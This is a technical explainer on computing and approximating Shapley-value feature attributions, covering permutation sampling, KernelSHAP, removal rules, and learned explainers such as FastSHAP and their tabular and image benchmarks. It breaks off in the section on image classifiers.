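# Learned approximations of Shapley-value explanations, and why they do not carry over directly to generated text

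## Shapley values, what they cost, and what a learned explainer replaces

A Shapley-value explanation divides a machine-learning model's output among the parts of its input. Suppose a bank's model reads a loan application and predicts a 0.8 probability that the applicant will default. The explanation gives each field of the application (missed payments, existing debt, postcode) a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between 0.8 and the prediction the model would make with no information about this applicant. For an image classifier, the parts might be patches of the image. For a language model, they might be words, sentences or whole documents in the prompt.

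Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s as a way to share a group's winnings among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Their use in machine learning spread after Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a version called SHAP. A single explanation can take hundreds or thousands of runs of the model, so researchers have trained second networks, called learned explainers, to output the explanation directly. These work for models that choose from a fixed list of answers, but models that write free text are harder to explain this way.

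### A prediction as a game

The players are the parts of the input that receive credit. Suppose there are $d$ of them, and write $D = \{1, \dots, d\}$ for the full set. A coalition $S$ is any subset of players left in the input while the others are removed. A value function $v$ gives each coalition one number, for example the default probability when only the columns in $S$ are visible. (How anyone removes a postcode from a model that expects a postcode is a real difficulty, which can wait until the arithmetic is in place.)

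When player $i$ joins coalition $S$, the value changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the player's marginal contribution. This depends on who is already there. Existing debt may matter a lot next to a record of missed payments and hardly at all without one. Shapley's solution is to let the players join one at a time, and to average each player's contribution over every possible order of joining:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

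Here $\phi_i(v)$ is the Shapley value of player $i$, the sum runs over every coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. The fraction is the share of the $d!$ orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to order the members of $S$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to order the players after $i$.

Four properties single out this formula, and no other rule has all of them:

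- Efficiency: the values sum to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, the value of the full input minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same value.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two.
- Dummy: a player that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

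For the loan applicant, feature 1 is missed payments, feature 2 is existing debt and feature 3 is the postcode. The eight coalitions have these made-up values: $v(\varnothing)=0.2$, $v(1)=0.5$, $v(2)=0.3$, $v(3)=0.2$, $v(1,2)=0.8$, $v(1,3)=0.5$, $v(2,3)=0.3$ and $v(1,2,3)=0.8$. The three features can be added in six orders.

| Order of joining | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
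| 1, 2, 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For feature 1 the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13(0.5-0.2) + \tfrac16(0.8-0.3) + \tfrac16(0.5-0.2) + \tfrac13(0.8-0.3) = 0.4$$

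The three values sum to 0.6, which is $0.8 - 0.2$, as efficiency requires. The postcode gets zero, as the dummy property requires.

Simpler methods assign credits that don't add up to the two features' combined effect of 0.6. Deleting one feature at a time from the full input gives missed payments 0.5 and debt 0.3, for a total of 0.8. Adding one feature at a time to the empty input gives them 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 0.4. Together, the two features add 0.2 more than the sum of these separate effects, and the Shapley value splits that extra 0.2 equally between them.

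### Why the exact answer is out of reach

The formula for one player pairs each coalition without that player with the same coalition plus that player. These pairs cover all $2^d$ coalitions, each with a non-zero weight. For an arbitrary model, no coalition's value can be worked out from the others, so an exact answer requires all of them. Three features require eight values and twelve require 4,096, which is manageable for a small model, but sixty require more than $10^{18}$.

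Some models allow exact Shapley values to be computed efficiently. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 24 algorithms, explains that linear models have a closed-form solution under some ways of removing features, and that the branching structure of decision trees permits exact values in reasonable time. In general, though, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in computation in the worst case. For neural networks, Shapley values therefore have to be estimated.

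### Permutation sampling

The first estimator, suggested by the table above, uses some of the orders instead of all of them. It shuffles the players, adds them one by one to an empty coalition, runs the model after each addition and credits each player with the resulting change in output. It repeats this with new shuffles and averages each player's credits. *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (Castro, Gómez and Tejada, 2009) works out the statistics of this kind of estimator for games in general.

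With $m$ shuffles of $d$ features, the procedure takes $md + 1$ model runs (*Selective Explanations*, 2024), so 30 shuffles of 60 features take 1,801. The estimates automatically satisfy efficiency, because the changes along any one order add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$. They are right on average but noisy, and halving the typical error takes about four times as many shuffles.

Using each shuffled order in reverse as well is an easy way to improve the estimate considerably. In the loan example, a single order yields either (0.3, 0.3, 0) or (0.5, 0.1, 0), both wrong, while averaging any order with its reverse yields exactly (0.4, 0.2, 0). *Shapley Values* (2025), an analysis of paired sampling, proves that one such pair is enough whenever features interact at most two at a time. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, but adding the reversed order still tends to reduce the noise.

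### KernelSHAP

The other standard estimator looks quite different. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP treats the explanation as a regression problem: find the additive rule that best imitates the game. An additive rule predicts the value of a coalition by starting from $v(\varnothing)$ and adding one fixed number for each player present. The problem is to choose those numbers so as to minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = v(D) - v(\varnothing)$$

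with the weights

$$\mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The weighting function $\mu$ is the Shapley kernel, and the condition on the right is the efficiency constraint. With exactly these weights, the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values, so the regression is more than a rough local approximation.

The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. This makes some sense, since a feature's own effect is easiest to see when nearly all the other features are absent or nearly all are present. For the empty and full coalitions, the formula divides by zero. Lundberg and Lee treat this as an infinite weight, which means the fit must be exact for those two coalitions, and the efficiency constraint enforces it.

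With three features, every remaining coalition has the same weight, 1/3, so the loan example is easy to check by hand. The values (0.4, 0.2, 0) are off by 0.1 on four of the six intermediate coalitions, for a total squared error of 0.04. The alternative (0.3, 0.3, 0) also sums to 0.6 and fits four coalitions exactly, but it is off by 0.2 on the other two, for a total of 0.08. No additive rule can fit this game exactly, because features 1 and 2 interact.

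This alone saves no computation, because the full sum still runs over all the coalitions. KernelSHAP instead samples coalitions at random, with probability proportional to the kernel, runs the model on them, and solves the regression on that sample. Solving the regression takes almost no computation compared with running the model.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, repeated the KernelSHAP estimation 250 times for one prediction on census income data and found that almost all the error was random scatter rather than systematic bias. They also derived a provably unbiased version, but it was less accurate because its estimates varied more. Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement (the players left out) sped up both versions. Chen and colleagues later compared the main estimators on tree-based models. The paired form of KernelSHAP converged fastest on datasets with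 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, it did worse than methods that handle features one at a time and take more samples for those whose contributions vary most. No single estimator is best, and all of them have to start sampling again for each new prediction.

### What it means to remove a feature

So far we have assumed that $v(S)$ is given. But a network with twelve inputs can't run on seven, so something has to replace the missing five. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues 26 explanation methods that depend on some such substitution, including grey pixels, blurring and a separate model for every subset of features. Three options dominate for Shapley values. In what follows, $f$ is the model, $x_S$ is the visible features of the input and $\bar S$ is the hidden ones.

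The simplest option is a fixed baseline, which gives each hidden feature a preset value $x'$, such as zero or the column's average, so that $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. This takes one model run per coalition, but the choice of baseline can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with a column for gender. If the column codes male as 0 and the baseline is all zeros, a man's gender gets a Shapley value of 0. Recoding the column so that male is 1, and adjusting the model to keep every prediction the same, changes that value to −10.

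The marginal average fills the hidden columns with values from many other rows of the data, instead of from one baseline, and averages the predictions, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. By linearity, the resulting Shapley values equal the average of the fixed-baseline Shapley values over those rows. With a background set of 100 rows, evaluating each coalition takes 100 model runs. Because the filled-in values are drawn without regard to the visible ones, the model may have to process inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as a person two metres tall who weighs fifteen kilograms.

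The conditional average, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, fills in hidden features only with values that are plausible given the visible ones. This avoids impossible combinations of feature values, but the average is hard to estimate. In an example from Chen and colleagues, hardly anyone in a dataset is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so there may be no matching rows to average over. A popular solution is a masking surrogate, a separate model trained to predict the original model's output from only the visible features. A perfectly trained surrogate outputs the conditional average and needs one run per coalition. It supplies only $v(S)$ and is separate from the explainer.

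The marginal and conditional averages can give very different Shapley values. Suppose a model returns feature 2, and feature 3 is an exact copy of feature 2. Both features average 0 and equal 1 for the input being explained. Under the marginal average, feature 2 gets a value of 1 and feature 3 gets 0. Under the conditional average, each gets 0.5, even though the model never uses feature 3, because knowing feature 3 reveals feature 2. This doesn't violate the dummy property, which concerns players that add nothing to the game, because feature 3 does add something in the conditional game. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

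Covert and colleagues favour the conditional average because, they argue, only it respects the standard rules of probability. Critics find it strange that this average can credit a feature the model ignores. Chen and colleagues argue that the two averages answer different questions, which seems the most sensible position. The marginal average describes the function the model computes, which suits debugging, while the conditional average describes the information the prediction depends on, which suits a search for hidden reliance on, say, a protected characteristic. The "true Shapley values" of a prediction therefore exist only relative to a removal rule, and any accuracy figure for an estimator depends on that rule.

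### Amortisation

Amortisation means doing a large amount of computation once, in training, so that each later explanation needs very little. Similar loan applications have similar explanations, but an estimator that starts afresh each time makes no use of this. A learned explainer is a network $g$ with parameters $\theta$ that takes an input $x$ and outputs all $d$ Shapley values in one pass. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gives a general form of the training objective, which minimises the average over many inputs of $\lVert g(x;\theta) - \phi(x) \rVert^2$, the squared distance between the network's output and the true or estimated Shapley values $\phi(x)$, for a suitable measure of distance. Computing those targets in bulk would take a great deal of computation, and *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) avoids it by training directly on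 KernelSHAP's least squares objective. The explainer replaces the sampling and regression for each new input. Training still uses a removal rule and still requires running the original model or its surrogate on a great many coalitions, but this happens before anyone asks for an explanation. Some accuracy is lost because a real network never fits perfectly, and two training runs give slightly different explainers. Whether training is worthwhile depends on the break-even point, the number of explanations after which it has taken less computation than estimating each one separately. If training uses as much computation as 10 million model runs and a separate estimate takes 2,000, that point comes at about 5,000 explanations.

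### How a language model writes, and how to score what it wrote

A classifier returns a probability for each class on a fixed list all at once, whereas a language model builds its answer in steps. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks one, either the most probable or a random draw, and appends it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until it produces a special token that marks the end. A response of 200 tokens takes about 200 steps in sequence, because each step needs the token chosen in the one before.

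An explanation needs a value function, and so it needs a number that says how strongly a given prompt supports a given response. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the response that the model generated. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Such products become tiny very quickly, so people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

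$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability about −1.02.

Because the response already exists, computing this sum takes one pass through the model and no generation. The model receives the prompt and the whole response together, and computes the probability of each response token from only the text before it. It does this for all positions in parallel, which gives all $T$ terms at once. This is called teacher forcing, a name that comes from training, where the model also receives the correct preceding text instead of its own guesses.

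Teacher forcing is convenient for explanations. Removing a document from the prompt and scoring the same response again gives the document's marginal contribution as the change in log-probability. Each coalition takes one pass, however long the response, and permutation sampling or KernelSHAP can then proceed as before. But because the response stays fixed, teacher forcing shows only that it has become less likely without the document, not what the model would have written instead.

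## FastSHAP on four tabular datasets

FastSHAP is a good first example of a learned explainer because it is complete and fairly simple, and several later systems reuse its loss. Jethani and colleagues start from an existing classifier $f$ and train two more networks, the explainer and a masking surrogate that supplies the coalition values.

### The masking surrogate

To train the surrogate, the procedure takes each row of the data, draws a random coalition $S$, overwrites every column outside $S$ with a mask value that never occurs in the data, and runs the surrogate on the result. It then adjusts the surrogate's weights to bring its class probabilities closer to the ones that $f$ gives for the complete row. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, scores the mismatch. With $K$ classes, the surrogate's training minimises

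$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\sum_{c=1}^{K} f_c(x)\,\log\frac{f_c(x)}{q_c(x_S)}\Bigr]$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the original model's probability for class $c$ on the full row and $q_c(x_S)$ is the surrogate's probability given only the visible columns. This requires no labels. The target is the original model's output, mistakes included.

The surrogate can't match $f$ on every row, because it has less information. Suppose two loan applicants are identical in the visible columns, and $f$ gives one a default probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5. The surrogate has to give both the same number, and their mean, 0.7, minimises the average divergence. For the same reason, a perfectly trained surrogate outputs the conditional average, which is the mean of $f$ over all rows with the same visible values. This optimum doesn't depend on how often each coalition comes up in training, but Jethani and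 colleagues still draw coalitions with the Shapley kernel's probabilities, so that the surrogate trains mostly on the coalitions that the explainer's training will use.

In practice, the surrogate only approximates the conditional average, and its errors carry over into the explanations. FastSHAP's accuracy figures do not measure these errors, because the reference Shapley values come from the same surrogate.

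### Training the explainer

With the surrogate fixed, its output for class $c$ becomes the value function, $v_{x,c}(S) = q_c(x_S)$. The explainer $g$ then trains by repeating these steps:

1. Draw a row $x$ from the data, a class $c$ uniformly from the $K$ classes, and a coalition $S$ with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel.
2. Run the explainer on $x$ to get $d$ numbers for class $c$, one per column.
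3. Add the same amount to each number, so that they sum to $v_{x,c}(D) - v_{x,c}(\varnothing)$.
4. Sum the corrected numbers for the columns in $S$, and compare the total with $v_{x,c}(S) - v_{x,c}(\varnothing)$.
5. Take a gradient step on the explainer's weights to reduce the squared difference.

Averaged over the random draws, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_{x,c}(S) - v_{x,c}(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} g_i(x,c;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

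and the correction in step 3, called additive efficient normalisation, is

$$g_i \;\leftarrow\; g_i + \frac{1}{d}\Bigl(v_{x,c}(D) - v_{x,c}(\varnothing) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j\Bigr)$$

This procedure doesn't need true Shapley values because it uses the same squared error as KernelSHAP, and the Shapley values minimise that error subject to efficiency. KernelSHAP fits $d$ numbers to one row's coalitions, while FastSHAP fits a single set of network weights that produces good estimates for every row. Each step needs the game's value only for the sampled coalition, the empty one and the full one, and the surrogate provides all three.

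FastSHAP draws the class uniformly during training instead of always using the predicted one, so the explainer trains as much on improbable classes as on probable ones. A user can then ask why a loan applicant might default even when the model assigns default a low probability.

A single coalition gives very noisy information about a row's Shapley values, so the practical version of FastSHAP averages over 32 to 64 coalitions per row and pairs each with its complement. It also processes rows in batches and computes the loss for all classes together. Jethani and colleagues found that using more coalitions per row generally brought the explainer's estimates closer to the true values on all four datasets. Pairing also helped for any fixed number of coalitions above one.

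### One step on the loan example

The three-feature game from the previous section has $v(\varnothing) = 0.2$ and $v(D) = 0.8$, and its Shapley values are (0.4, 0.2, 0) for missed payments, existing debt and postcode. If a half-trained explainer outputs (0.3, 0.2, 0.2), the values sum to 0.7 instead of the required 0.6, so the correction subtracts 1/30 from each and gives (0.267, 0.167, 0.167).

If the sampled coalition is {1, 2}, its value is 0.8, a gain of 0.6 over the empty coalition. The explainer's numbers for features 1 and 2 sum to 0.433, which is 0.167 too low, so the squared error is 0.028. Reducing this error moves all three features' numbers in the right direction. The numbers for features 1 and 2 rise, and because the correction holds the total at 0.6, the postcode's number falls by twice as much as each of them rises.

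The correction itself also helped a little, reducing the squared distance to the true values from 0.050 to 0.047. It is guaranteed to reduce this distance whenever the total is wrong. All the estimates with the correct total form a plane that contains the true Shapley values, and the correction moves the estimate to the nearest point on that plane. By Pythagoras' theorem, this brings the estimate closer to every point on the plane, including the true Shapley values, even when they have not been computed.

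### A loss that stops above zero

Suppose the explainer now outputs exactly (0.4, 0.2, 0). As in the KernelSHAP example, the total squared error over the six intermediate coalitions is 0.04. The loss is the average over the six, 0.04/6, or about 0.0067. Training on a single coalition could still raise or lower the explainer's outputs, but these changes average to zero over the six.

The general pattern is that the loss has two parts. Zhang and colleagues show that it equals a weighted squared distance from the true Shapley values plus a constant that doesn't depend on the explainer. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, turn this into a bound. If $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss at the exact values and the explainer satisfies efficiency, the average distance between its output and the true values is at most

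$$\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^*)}, \qquad H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$$

In the loan example, the corrected guess has a loss of 0.0222 over all six coalitions, 0.0156 above the minimum. With $d = 3$, the bound is $\sqrt{3 \times 0.0156} = 0.216$, which equals the guess's distance from (0.4, 0.2, 0).

A loss near the floor means the explanations are accurate, but nobody knows where the floor is without already having the Shapley values. A loss of 0.0222 means a mediocre explainer in this game, but a perfect explainer would have the same loss if features 1 and 2 together added about 0.37 beyond their separate effects, instead of 0.2. Two explainers for the same game share the same floor, so the loss can rank them and show when to stop training. Measuring how far off either one is requires running a slow estimator on a sample of rows and comparing the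 results.

### Why the global optimum is exact

Jethani and colleagues prove in their appendix that a sufficiently flexible explainer that reaches the lowest possible loss outputs exact Shapley values. The loss is an average over pairs of a row and a class, and the explainer's weights affect each pair's term only through the $d$ numbers it outputs for that pair. If the network is flexible enough to set those numbers independently for every pair, minimising the average is the same as minimising each term on its own. With the efficiency correction in place, each term is a constrained least squares problem whose unique solution is the pair's Shapley values.

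The argument relies on several conditions:

- Training can draw freely from the distribution of inputs, or the dataset is large enough to stand in for it.
- The network has enough capacity to represent the function from rows to Shapley values.
- The optimiser finds the global minimum.
- Shapley values change continuously with the input, which is what the standard theorem about neural networks' ability to approximate functions requires.

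Continuity is the easiest condition to satisfy, because a neural surrogate's output varies smoothly with the visible columns and a Shapley value is a weighted sum of such outputs. The other conditions hold only approximately. Even if they held exactly, the result would cover only inputs that the distribution can produce, so it gives no guarantee for an applicant unlike any in the data.

The implementation makes three further assumptions that are unrelated to the proof. Every input must have the same number of features $d$, because the explainer's last layer has a fixed width. The set of $K$ classes must be known before training, and the explainer outputs one vector of $d$ Shapley values for each class. Calls to the value function must also take little compute, because with 32 coalitions per row, a single pass over 40,000 rows takes 1.28 million surrogate runs, and training makes many passes.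 These assumptions are easy to meet for a table with a yes-or-no label and a small network, but much harder to meet when the output is text.

### Accuracy on the four tables

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on four public datasets, each with a yes-or-no label.

| Dataset | Features | What the model predicts | Model explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census (US, 1994) | 12 | Income above $50,000 | Boosted trees |
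| Bank marketing | 17 | Customer opens a term deposit | Neural network |
| Online news | 60 | More than 1,400 shares | Neural network |
| Bankruptcy | 96 | Company goes bankrupt | Boosted trees |

The surrogates and explainers were small networks with two or three layers of 128 units. The researchers ran KernelSHAP on each test row until it converged and used the result as ground truth. They then measured how many model evaluations the usual estimators need to get as close to that ground truth as the explainer does in a single pass. The results for the census, news and bankruptcy data are below.

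| Estimator | Evaluations needed to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP, paired coalitions | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling, each order also reversed | 200–500 |

Across all four datasets, FastSHAP is at least 600 times faster than the original KernelSHAP and 200 times faster than the best alternative. The second figure is fairer, because anyone who cares about speed would use the paired or reversed versions. Both figures count one pass of the explainer as one evaluation of the model. They also leave out the computation used in training, which strongly affects how many explanations are needed to make training worthwhile. The speedups are for matching FastSHAP's accuracy, which is fixed once training ends. KernelSHAP keeps improving with more samples and will eventually become more accurate than FastSHAP.

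FastSHAP was also faster in clock time. When Zhang and colleagues reran the census, news and bankruptcy experiments on one graphics card, FastSHAP took 0.004 to 0.005 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 4.4, 66 and 97 seconds respectively. Training the explainer took 2 to 16 minutes.

Some of FastSHAP's advantage might come from the surrogate, which makes the game smoother and perhaps easier to learn. To check, Jethani and colleagues trained explainers on the marketing data with three value functions: the surrogate, the marginal average, and a fixed baseline that replaces a missing number with the column's mean and a missing category with its most common value. In every case, the other estimators needed at least 200 evaluations, and sometimes nearly 1,000, to match one pass through the explainer. The advantage therefore comes from amortisation and doesn't depend on the removal rule, at least on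 this 17-column table.

Another experiment varied how the explainer enforces efficiency. Instead of the correction, the explainer can use a penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows as the total moves further from its target. The figures are average distances from the true Shapley values, so lower is better.

| Correction | Census | Census, with penalty | Bankruptcy | Bankruptcy, with penalty |
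|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training and use | 0.0229 | 0.0261 | 0.0295 | 0.0320 |
| In use only | 0.0406 | 0.0452 | 0.0407 | 0.0473 |
| None | 0.0501 | 0.0513 | 0.0408 | 0.0474 |

Using the correction during training more than halves the error on census. Adding it only afterwards helps less, and on the bankruptcy data it does almost nothing. This may be because the correction fixes only the error in the total, which is one direction out of 96. It probably has a larger effect during training because the network no longer has to learn the total and can fit the differences between columns. The penalty slightly increased the error in every row.

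### A harder test on 25 tables

Four datasets is a small sample, and FastSHAP's developers chose them. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with FastSHAP on 25 datasets, using FastSHAP's default settings. They report $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect explanation and 0 for one no better than giving every feature the same average value.

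FastSHAP did very well on many of the 25 datasets, scoring 0.996 on Abalone (predicting the age of shellfish), 0.986 on Higgs (particle physics) and 0.983 on Elevators (aircraft control). Its median score was 0.89, but it scored below 0.4 on six datasets and below zero on two of those. Its lowest score was −0.615, on Indian Pines, which has 220 features.

The number of features doesn't fully explain the failures. Two of the tables, Adult and Ada Prior, have 14 features each, yet FastSHAP scored 0.853 on the first and 0.042 on the second. Adult has about 44,000 training rows and Ada Prior has 2,737. All six failures have fewer than 200 training rows per feature, and only one of the other 19 tables does. This pattern would be expected if the proof's least secure condition is that the dataset is large enough. The evidence isn't conclusive, since some of the six also have scores that vary widely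 from row to row, and tuning might have fixed others. But it is a reason to check a FastSHAP explainer against a slow estimator before trusting it on a small, wide table.

Alkhatib and colleagues' own method, ViaSHAP, uses one network to both predict and explain, instead of training a separate explainer. The network outputs a number for each feature, and the sum of those numbers is the prediction. Training combines the ordinary prediction loss with a FastSHAP-style loss that makes the numbers the Shapley values of the network's output. On 21 of the 25 tables, these values were more accurate than FastSHAP's explanations of the same network, and on Ada Prior the score rose to 0.887. The method can explain only the network it trains, so someone who already has a model to explain would have to replace it.

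### Tabular foundation models

FastSHAP and ViaSHAP both need a new training run for every dataset. Much of the 2026 work on tables tries to avoid this retraining by using tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on huge numbers of synthetic tables. The best-known is TabPFN. It takes a whole labelled table and some new rows as input, and predicts the new rows' labels in one pass without changing its weights. Such a model can be used for Shapley values in at least three ways.

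*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) presents ShapPFN, the most direct descendant of FastSHAP. ShapPFN applies ViaSHAP's idea to a small version of TabPFN, so each prediction is a base value plus one contribution per feature. It was trained on 256,000 synthetic tables using the usual prediction loss plus the kernel-weighted squared error, with the marginal average as the removal rule. It needs no training on the user's own data. On 14 real datasets, its contributions matched KernelSHAP's with an average $R^2$ of 0.963, and it took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. The same network trained without the Shapley loss reached an $R^2$ of only 0.179, so the additive design alone doesn't produce Shapley values.

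Those 14 datasets all have about ten features or fewer, because KernelSHAP was too slow on the rest. It is unknown whether the explanations stay accurate on tables with more features, and the training tables had only two to five. ShapPFN also predicts less well than the full TabPFN. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, it averaged 0.848 over a larger benchmark, compared with 0.872 for the full TabPFN and 0.848 for the small TabPFN it is based on. Like ViaSHAP, ShapPFN explains only its own predictions.

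In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) keep the user's model and use TabPFN to compute the value function. For each coalition, they give TabPFN a table with only the visible columns and use the original model's predictions as the labels. TabPFN's output for a new row then estimates the conditional average for that coalition. They do this for every coalition and apply the Shapley formula to get the explanation, with no sampling error.

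They tested this on five versions of real datasets, with 7 to 14 features each. The true Shapley values are unknown, so they scored each method by the average squared difference between the model's full prediction and the estimated coalition value. Even a perfect conditional average would score above zero because it can't recover the hidden columns. TabPFN scored best on three of the five. On an eight-feature version of Abalone, it beat the previous best method by 3.3% and took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, although TabPFN ran on a GPU and the older method on a CPU.

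The other two models were a random forest and boosted trees, whose predictions jump as inputs change. TabPFN did worse on both. Olsen and Christensen call the difference marginal. That is fair for the Adult data (0.029 against 0.026) but not for the wine data, where TabPFN's best score was 0.129 and a random forest's was 0.071. Both scores include the floor, so the gap in actual error is proportionally larger. However, the random forest took more than nine hours, while TabPFN took less than half an hour.

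This approach speeds up the value function but doesn't reduce the exponential number of coalitions. Adult's 14 features require 16,384 of them, and the most accurate TabPFN runs took about three days to explain 162 rows. Giving TabPFN the full table once and marking columns as missing for each coalition, as FastSHAP does with its surrogate, is faster but much less accurate. On the eight-feature Abalone data, one version of TabPFN scored 5.8 this way, against 1.14 with a separate table for each coalition. Olsen and Christensen suspect that TabPFN's synthetic training tables rarely had entire columns missing. Adding masked rows to the table helped a lot but didn't close the gap. FastSHAP's surrogate is trained on masked inputs, and a general ability to handle missing values evidently doesn't replace that training.

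*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026), the most ambitious of the three, estimates explanations without any access to the model. Its intended users include someone who was refused a loan by a proprietary system, or an auditor with a file of past decisions. Its input is a table of rows and the hidden model's predictions for them. To train ExplainerPFN, Fonseca and Stoyanovich generated synthetic tables from random causal graphs and fitted a small neural network to each. They then computed each network's Shapley values, exactly for tables with few enough columns and by permutation sampling for the rest. ExplainerPFN learned to predict these values from the rows and predictions alone. A final step rescales its output and enforces the efficiency property.

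On 11 public datasets, with a random forest as the hidden model, the correlation between ExplainerPFN's estimates and the true Shapley values ranged from 0.098 to 0.897, with a median of 0.443. ExplainerPFN often gets the direction and relative order of effects right but their sizes wrong, and it gets worse as the number of features grows. In a test on health insurance coverage in Alabama with four features, the correlation was 0.32. ExplainerPFN tracked the effects of income and schooling well but exaggerated the effect of age.

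Fonseca and Stoyanovich compared ExplainerPFN with models given a few real explanations. An ordinary TabPFN given ten did better on seven of the 11 datasets. So if an auditor can get even ten real explanations from a company, using them usually works better than relying on ExplainerPFN's prior training.

They also argue that no method could recover the hidden model's Shapley values from data and predictions, because different models can make the same predictions but have different Shapley values. This is true for the marginal average, because two models that read different copies of the same column make identical predictions but get different Shapley values. But the conditional average depends only on how inputs and predictions vary together, which a large enough table of both determines. Olsen and Christensen's method uses only such a table. So does FastSHAP with a masking surrogate, since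 the surrogate trains on the original model's predictions for complete rows and the explainer trains on the surrogate. An auditor with a large file of inputs and predicted probabilities could therefore train FastSHAP without ever running the hidden model. ExplainerPFN makes most sense when the file is too small for that.

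## FastSHAP on image classifiers

The widest table in FastSHAP's tests had 96 columns, but a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, so for images the players are square patches rather than single pixels. Jethani and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny images, and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Each has ten classes. The loss and the masking surrogate work as they do for tables, but the explainer has a different architecture, its accuracy is much harder to check, and training takes hours instead of minutes.

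### One map for each class

The classifier is a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. Its intermediate layers produce a grid with numbers describing each part of the image, and its last layers average over the grid and compute one probability per class. The explainer is the same network cut off where the grid is 14 × 14, with a new final layer that converts the numbers at each grid position into $K$ numbers, one per class. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each position corresponds to a patch of 16 × 16 pixels. With ten classes, the output is 14 × 14 × 10 = 1,960 numbers, which form ten heat maps.

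The set of classes is therefore built into the explainer's output layer. Each class has its own weights there, so an explainer built for ten classes cannot produce a map for an eleventh. This does not limit its use with a classifier, whose own last layer has the same fixed list of classes.

Jethani and colleagues left out the efficiency correction in the image experiments, so a map's numbers need not sum to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$. In theory this does little harm, because without the constraint, the numbers that minimise the loss differ from the Shapley values by the same amount for every player. In the loan example they are (0.36, 0.16, −0.04), each 0.04 below the Shapley values (0.4, 0.2, 0). The players keep the same order, and applying the correction afterwards would recover the exact values. However, a real network doesn't reach the minimum, and in the experiments on tabular data the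 correction helped most when applied during training.

### Inclusion and exclusion curves

An image with 196 patches has about $10^{59}$ coalitions, so its Shapley values cannot be computed exactly. Running KernelSHAP to convergence, as was done for the tabular data, is too slow for a whole test set of images. Covert and colleagues later ran it to convergence on 100 Imagenette images with a different classifier, and each image took between 30 minutes and two hours, even with paired sampling.

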